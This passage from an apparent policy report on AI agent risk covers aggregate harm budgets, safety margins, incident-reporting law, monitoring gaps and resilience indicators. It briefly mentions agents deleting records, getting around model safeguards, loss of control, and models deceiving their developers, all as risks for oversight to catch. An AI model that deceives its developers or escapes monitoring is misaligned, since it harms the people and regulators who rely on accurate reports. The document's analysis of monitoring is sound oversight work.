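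Their main practical advice is that developers leave a margin of safety by acting when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For open-weight models, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can improve the model and remove its safeguards after release. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

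Raman and colleagues also warn against thresholds so low that any detectable increase counts as intolerable. Such thresholds would penalize developers for testing carefully, since more sensitive tests detect more small increases. Small increases should instead lead to further tests and safeguards.

On baselines, they accept comparisons with other models as one source of evidence, but not the only one. Because more models come out each year, they expect such comparisons to let total risk grow exponentially. They also hold that existing, unmitigated risk doesn't justify adding more.

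One proposal would have governments decide how much harm society will accept and developers prove that their models stay below that level. It cites a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment when the model crossed a threshold. The survey does not establish what the thresholds should be.

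### Objections to limiting the total

The benefits of agents also add up, and many people would object that a limit on total harm ignores them. If each of the 73 billion office tasks saves a firm 10 cents, the agents are worth $7.3 billion a year, five times the harm they cause. That is a good argument against banning the agents, but not against making them safer. If a check that stopped 14 of every 15 harmful actions cost half a cent per task, it would cost $365 million a year and prevent about $1.36 billion of harm.

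But if each check cost five cents, the total would be $3.65 billion, far more than the harm the checks prevent. A $100 million budget would then be too strict, at least on financial grounds. A regulator should look at the cost of prevention before setting the budget. It should also ask who pays and who gains, because the firms that save time may not be the ones that lose records. Raman and colleagues reject such trade-offs for intolerable risks, but they want regulators to give guidance on weighing benefits against lesser risks.

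Companies can also argue that nobody can attribute the total to any one of them. Williams and colleagues answer with the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure there, but courts in some countries would still hold every operator liable. A regulator has an easier task than a court because it can divide a budget by market share without proving who caused a particular loss.

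One company's share of the total risk is also disputed. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten leading developers, the risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter objected with an example of three developers, each with a probability of 80%. If these are independent chances of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. If each chance is 1%, removing one developer cuts the total by about a third. The post's arithmetic is therefore roughly right when the individual risks are small and similar, but not when each is large.

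No company can see the risks across the whole industry. A developer may discover a way around its own model's safeguards without knowing that it also works on three other companies' models. Mehta proposes a public coordinator that would collect reports from all the companies and raise an alarm when, for example, the same method works on models from two or more of them in a short period. This would take time, since regulators needed decades of reports from banks before they could measure the links between banks. A government could also misuse the information to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes, so Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data and an expiry date after which legislators would have to renew the system.

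Uncertainty about total harm leaves the decision open only when the limit falls within the estimated range. In the office-agent case, the estimate runs from about $160 million to $13 billion. The agents would exceed a limit of $100 million even at the low end and comply with a limit of $20 billion even at the high end, but a limit of $1 billion would leave the decision open. This limits the most serious worry, which is that uncertain totals could justify any restriction because somebody can always imagine a larger number.

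A regulator can reduce the room for abuse by announcing in advance which estimate in the range of possible harm it will use. It could use the high estimate for irreversible harm, such as harm from the release of dangerous open weights, and the central estimate for harm that firms can repair. It could also make restrictions temporary until it has better data.

### Who can act on a total

A limit only matters if somebody has the power and a reason to enforce it.

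| Actor | Powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model, restrict access, withdraw a hosted model | Sees only its own users and cannot recall open weights |
| Deployer | Remove permissions, require approval, stop using the agent | Gains little by preventing a rare loss |
| Insurer | Raise prices, demand precautions, limit or refuse cover | Has no reason to prevent losses that it does not insure |
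| Regulator | Set a budget, collect data from everyone, fine companies or restrict releases | Needs legal authority and technical staff |

In the intrusion case, developers can do the most to reduce harm at first, because they decide who gets access to the strongest models. Their influence ends when attackers move to open-weight models. After that, the total harm depends more on how quickly potential victims fix their systems.

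Deployers have a larger role with office agents because they control the agents' permissions. But a firm that expects to lose $20 a year has little reason to do much about it. An insurer covering 100,000 such firms expects to lose $2 million a year, so it has a reason to insist on cheap precautions. It also faces the risk of a shared fault. If half the firms use the same model and each claims $2,000 in one week, the insurer owes $100 million. It might therefore limit how many firms it covers for any one model, which would be a small private risk budget. Insurers can do this without a new law, but if a firm's agent deletes a customer's records, that customer may have no claim on the firm's policy.

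Only a regulator can set a limit for every company, including those that would rather not take part. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic failure is acceptable. In 2026, Mehta suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a similar role in AI, but neither agency had a mandate at the time to require incident reports or enforce limits. The scheme would therefore have to start as a voluntary one, and the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

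In the filing case, the public office's capacity sets the budget. The office has room for 1,000 extra submissions a week, but agents send 2,000. Developers can't fairly decide which lawful submissions to block, and insurers have nothing to insure. The office could charge fees, but these would keep out poorer applicants first. A legislature could instead increase that capacity by paying for more staff and recover some of the cost from the companies that sell the agents.

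## Checking estimates against incidents and use data after release

A limit on total harm is useful only if someone can tell whether agents are staying within it. Before release, assessors have to rely on tests and assumptions. After release, they can count real events, but firms notice only some of these and report even fewer. Assessors also usually depend on someone else's records for the number of tasks that could have gone wrong.

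### Who holds the evidence

| Data | Who holds them | What they miss | Effect of under-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per task | Firms that use the agents | Mistakes that nobody notices or thinks worth recording | The failure rate looks too low |
| Reports from affected third parties | Developers, firms, insurers and regulators that receive complaints | People who don't know that an agent caused their loss | Harm outside the firm looks too small |
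| Near-misses | Firms and developers whose software blocks actions | Attempts that no control could detect | Controls can look better or worse than they are |
| Statistics on use | Developers that host their own models | Open-weight models, and the consequences of an agent's actions | The failure rate looks too high, because the assessor divides by too few tasks |

The people harmed are often outside the firm that runs the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations give affected outsiders a way to report control incidents. But outsiders can report only harm they have noticed, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted in July 2026 knew about the break-ins. In the intrusion case, a victim may discover the attack without learning that criminals used an agent. Police and insurers then record an ordinary break-in, so their figure for total losses is right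 but the share they attribute to agents is too low.

Records of near-misses can make controls look better or worse than they are. Suppose a firm's controls stop 14 of every 15 harmful attempts, as the $100 million budget for office agents required. Out of 150 attempts, they block 140 and let ten through. If the firm notices only one of those ten, its records show one failure in 141 attempts, about one-ninth of the true failure rate. If it notices all ten but logs only 14 of the blocked attempts, the controls seem to stop just 58% of attempts. The first error is more likely, because software can log blocked actions automatically, while a deleted file may go unnoticed for months.

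### Gaps in monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected such problems for NIST, which published the report as AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and the comments from three workshops in 2025, and sorted monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- Operations: whether the service runs consistently
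- Human factors: how people and the system interact
- Security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system
- Compliance: whether the system follows laws and rules
- Large-scale impacts: whether the system promotes "human flourishing"

Only the last category comes close to capturing aggregate harm, and it is one of the least developed. Rao and colleagues cite another paper's question of how an incident log could record harm spread over thousands of people when no individual can observe it. They also limited their report to monitoring AI systems and the components those systems interact with directly, so a company could cover all six categories without tracking indicators for society as a whole, such as the queue in the public office.

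Many of the other gaps exist because information doesn't reach anyone who could combine it. A developer may not know how its customers use a model unless they share that information. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and employees may use agents through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Workshop participants also saw little incentive to report incidents and were unsure where to report them. Even good data on use is incomplete. Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations with Claude, can't establish for certain what users intend or show the full effects on society.

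Most of these gaps make harm look smaller, but surveys can exaggerate it. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up feedback forms unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues record what practitioners find difficult, not how many incidents go unreported, so assessors can't take a reporting rate from their work.

In the filing case, the office can check the estimate without incident reports by counting the submissions it receives. The estimate was 2,000 extra submissions a week, of which the office could process 1,000, so the backlog would grow by 1,000 a week. If the backlog grows by only 300, there are 1,300 extra submissions and the estimate was too high. The count doesn't show how many of the extra submissions came from agents.

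NIST has also started work on how organisations should respond to incidents. Its November 2 notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced IR 8621, a report on a May 14 workshop with more than 400 attendees. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improving the collection and sharing of evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The report summarises participants' views and creates no reporting requirements.

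NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, outlines one line of work on attacks on AI and another on misuse and malfunction that emphasizes national security and public safety. Few office mistakes would be serious enough for the second kind of work. Another presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports of qualifying incidents to a government body. Companies could still tell each other about small events through the informal exchange, but nobody would have to count them.

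### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 sets its deadlines in the law itself.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
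| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| What they report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control, catastrophic risks that materialise, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
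| How fast | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU rules cover more kinds of harm and set shorter deadlines for some of them. But under both sets of rules, the time limit starts only when the developer learns of the harm. If a firm discovers a deletion six months after it happened and never tells the developer, no deadline applies.

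Many small related events would probably never be reported under either system. SB 53 doesn't cover ordinary office mistakes. The EU sets no dollar threshold for "serious harm to property", but a $2,000 loss is unlikely to qualify, and neither the Act nor the Code tells developers to add such losses together. The Code does ask a developer that reports a serious incident to include related patterns, such as combined data on near-misses, so the AI Office may learn about some small events that way.

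Privacy is a possible exception. If an office agent sends a customer a document full of personal data, the leak could breach a law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody loses money. The EU rules would cover the backlog in the filing case only if the delay led to serious harm, and the developer would also have to learn that its model was involved.

### Why public databases do not give rates

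Rao and colleagues name three public collections. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers events from news coverage. The AI Incident Database groups published reports, many of them news articles, by the event they describe. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm, so adding its count to the database's would count the same events twice.

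These databases are good sources of examples. A reader can learn how a failure happened, who was harmed and whether something similar has happened before. But each database has its own criteria for inclusion, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what journalists cover. Journalists are more likely to report a false tip to the police than an invoice that an agent paid twice.

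The databases also don't record how many tasks went well. Stein found that monthly downloads of agent tools rose 175-fold in about a year. If actual use had grown as much and recorded incidents had risen tenfold, incidents per use would have fallen by 94%. Each use would have become much safer, but total harm could still have risen tenfold.

### 500 reports instead of 730,000 events

Suppose an assessor expected 730,000 harmful events from office agents in a year and a regulator receives 500 reports. The estimate looks absurdly high, but only if firms report a reasonable share of events. The number of events is the number of reports divided by the share reported:

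| Share of events reported | Implied number of events | Loss at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | $10 million |
| 1% | 50,000 | $100 million |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | $1 billion |
| 0.068%, or 1 in 1,460 | 730,000 | $1.46 billion |
| 0.01% | 5 million | $10 billion |

The original estimate was 146 times too high if 10% of events are reported, and almost seven times too low if 0.01% are. At 1%, the agents would exactly meet the $100 million budget, so the regulator's decision depends on the reporting share, which isn't in the reports. Chance matters much less, because a count of 500 has a margin of error of about 9% if events are independent, while the plausible reporting shares differ by a factor of 1,000.

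An assessor should therefore write down the expected reporting share before release, because it is too easy to choose a share afterwards that makes the estimate fit the reports. Someone who expected a share of 1% would predict 7,300 reports, and receiving only 500 would be strong evidence that either the estimate or the assumed share was wrong.

An audit can estimate how many harmful events go unreported. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of 2,000 deployments for a year, in which the original estimate predicts 20 harmful events. If they find 20, the total across all deployments is probably between about 450,000 and 1.1 million, and firms are reporting roughly one event in 1,460. If they find none, the rule of three puts the total below about 110,000, and the original estimate was much too high.

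The audit would be expensive, because checking each of the two million tasks in the sample for five minutes would take about 167,000 hours. Auditors could use software to select only tasks that involve deletions, payments or messages to outsiders, but they would then miss any harm that took another form.

Comparing two sets of records is cheaper. Suppose insurers hold 2,000 claims for such mistakes, and 20 of them also appear among the regulator's 500 reports. About 1% of the insured events were therefore reported. If the same share holds for all events, the 500 reports suggest a total of 50,000. But a firm with a large loss is more likely both to claim and to report, so the share of small mistakes that get reported is probably lower and the total higher.

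The same tendency makes the average reported loss higher than the loss from a typical event. If the 500 reported events cost an average of $50,000, an assessor who applied that figure to all 730,000 events would get $36.5 billion, 25 times the original estimate.

The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. If a new law or a scandal doubles that share from 0.1% to 0.2%, the regulator will receive 1,000 reports instead of 500, even if agents have become no more dangerous. Repeating the audit each year would distinguish changes in reporting from changes in harm.

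Better monitoring could reduce the guesswork. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, developers and officials from several countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. Those on monitoring include:

- watching groups of deployed agents for coordinated misuse
- identifying agents so that people can trace their actions
- tracing harmful open-weight models to their origin
- sharing reports of serious cyber incidents that involve AI

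Identifying agents would help most with the filing case, because the office could count the submissions agents made. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timestamps and details in an incident report might reveal the user's identity, even if the agent's identifier did not. Criminals would also avoid using identifiers.

### How much harm a society can absorb

The Singapore priorities also treat societal resilience as a main research area, since prevention will sometimes fail. Resilience affects total harm because the same mistake can cost much less where people can recover from it. Suppose a deleted folder costs $200 if the firm has a backup and $2,000 if it doesn't. With 730,000 deletions, a country where 90% of firms have backups loses $277 million, and one where 10% have them loses $1.33 billion, even though tests of the agent would give the same result in both.

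*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare such conditions, using indicators grouped under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, which depends on factors such as emergency teams and how quickly organisations install security fixes. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

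They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks.

| Indicator for Australia | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with ten or more staff that had cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average of 19.5% |
| Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% | None given |
| Global Cybersecurity Index | Top tier | Other countries |
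| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average of 4.6 |
| Score for health supply chains, including emergency stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |

The results show why Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. Australia is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, but few of its government bodies follow the required practices. Its high rate of cyberattacks could mean that Australian businesses are more exposed or that they are better at noticing attacks. Incident reports have the same problem. Some indicators are also rough proxies. For example, the number of cybersecurity professionals is based on the number of developers on GitHub, most of whom may know little about security.

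The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an adequate level of resilience or gathered the same data for other countries. They could therefore suggest improvements, such as larger stockpiles and better government cybersecurity, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough. The framework also does not convert an indicator into money or lives. An assessor can use it to decide whether *h* should be higher in one country than another, but needs separate evidence on how much higher.

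It also left out loss of control, because the definitions were not developed enough. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy agents. It uses 16 indicators, based mainly on the Berkeley profile for agents, to assess how a company's decisions affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures.

| Capacity | Indicators |
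|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reach of deployment, scope of autonomy, presenting agents as if they were employees, limits on use |
| Coping | Rapid intervention, activity logs, human review of risky decisions, repair of errors |
| Adaptive | Agent identity, incident disclosure, rewards for finding faults, risk thresholds, capability tests, outside adversarial testing |
| Adaptive, with lasting effects on society | AI tools for defence, controls that customers can manage |

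Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents, searching for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. The documents had strong evidence of activity logs, agent identity and capability tests, all of which also help to sell the products. Evidence was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money, such as compensating people harmed by agents. The documents disclosed little about incidents. Microsoft stated that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunction, but Simons and colleagues point out that this depends on what counts as incident-level. Recording the statement as zero harmful events would be the same mistake as counting 500 reports as 500 events.

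The analysis covers what Microsoft discloses, and the company may do more or less than it publishes. The coding also needs checking. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their evidence table lists a Microsoft product that detects and stops risky actions while an agent is running. They have not yet tested whether two people would code the documents the same way.

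Nobody has shown that companies with better coverage of the indicators cause less harm, either. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing coverage with incident databases. That test would need each company's number of uses and the share of its incidents that are reported. Otherwise, a company that discloses its incidents could look more dangerous than one that keeps them secret.
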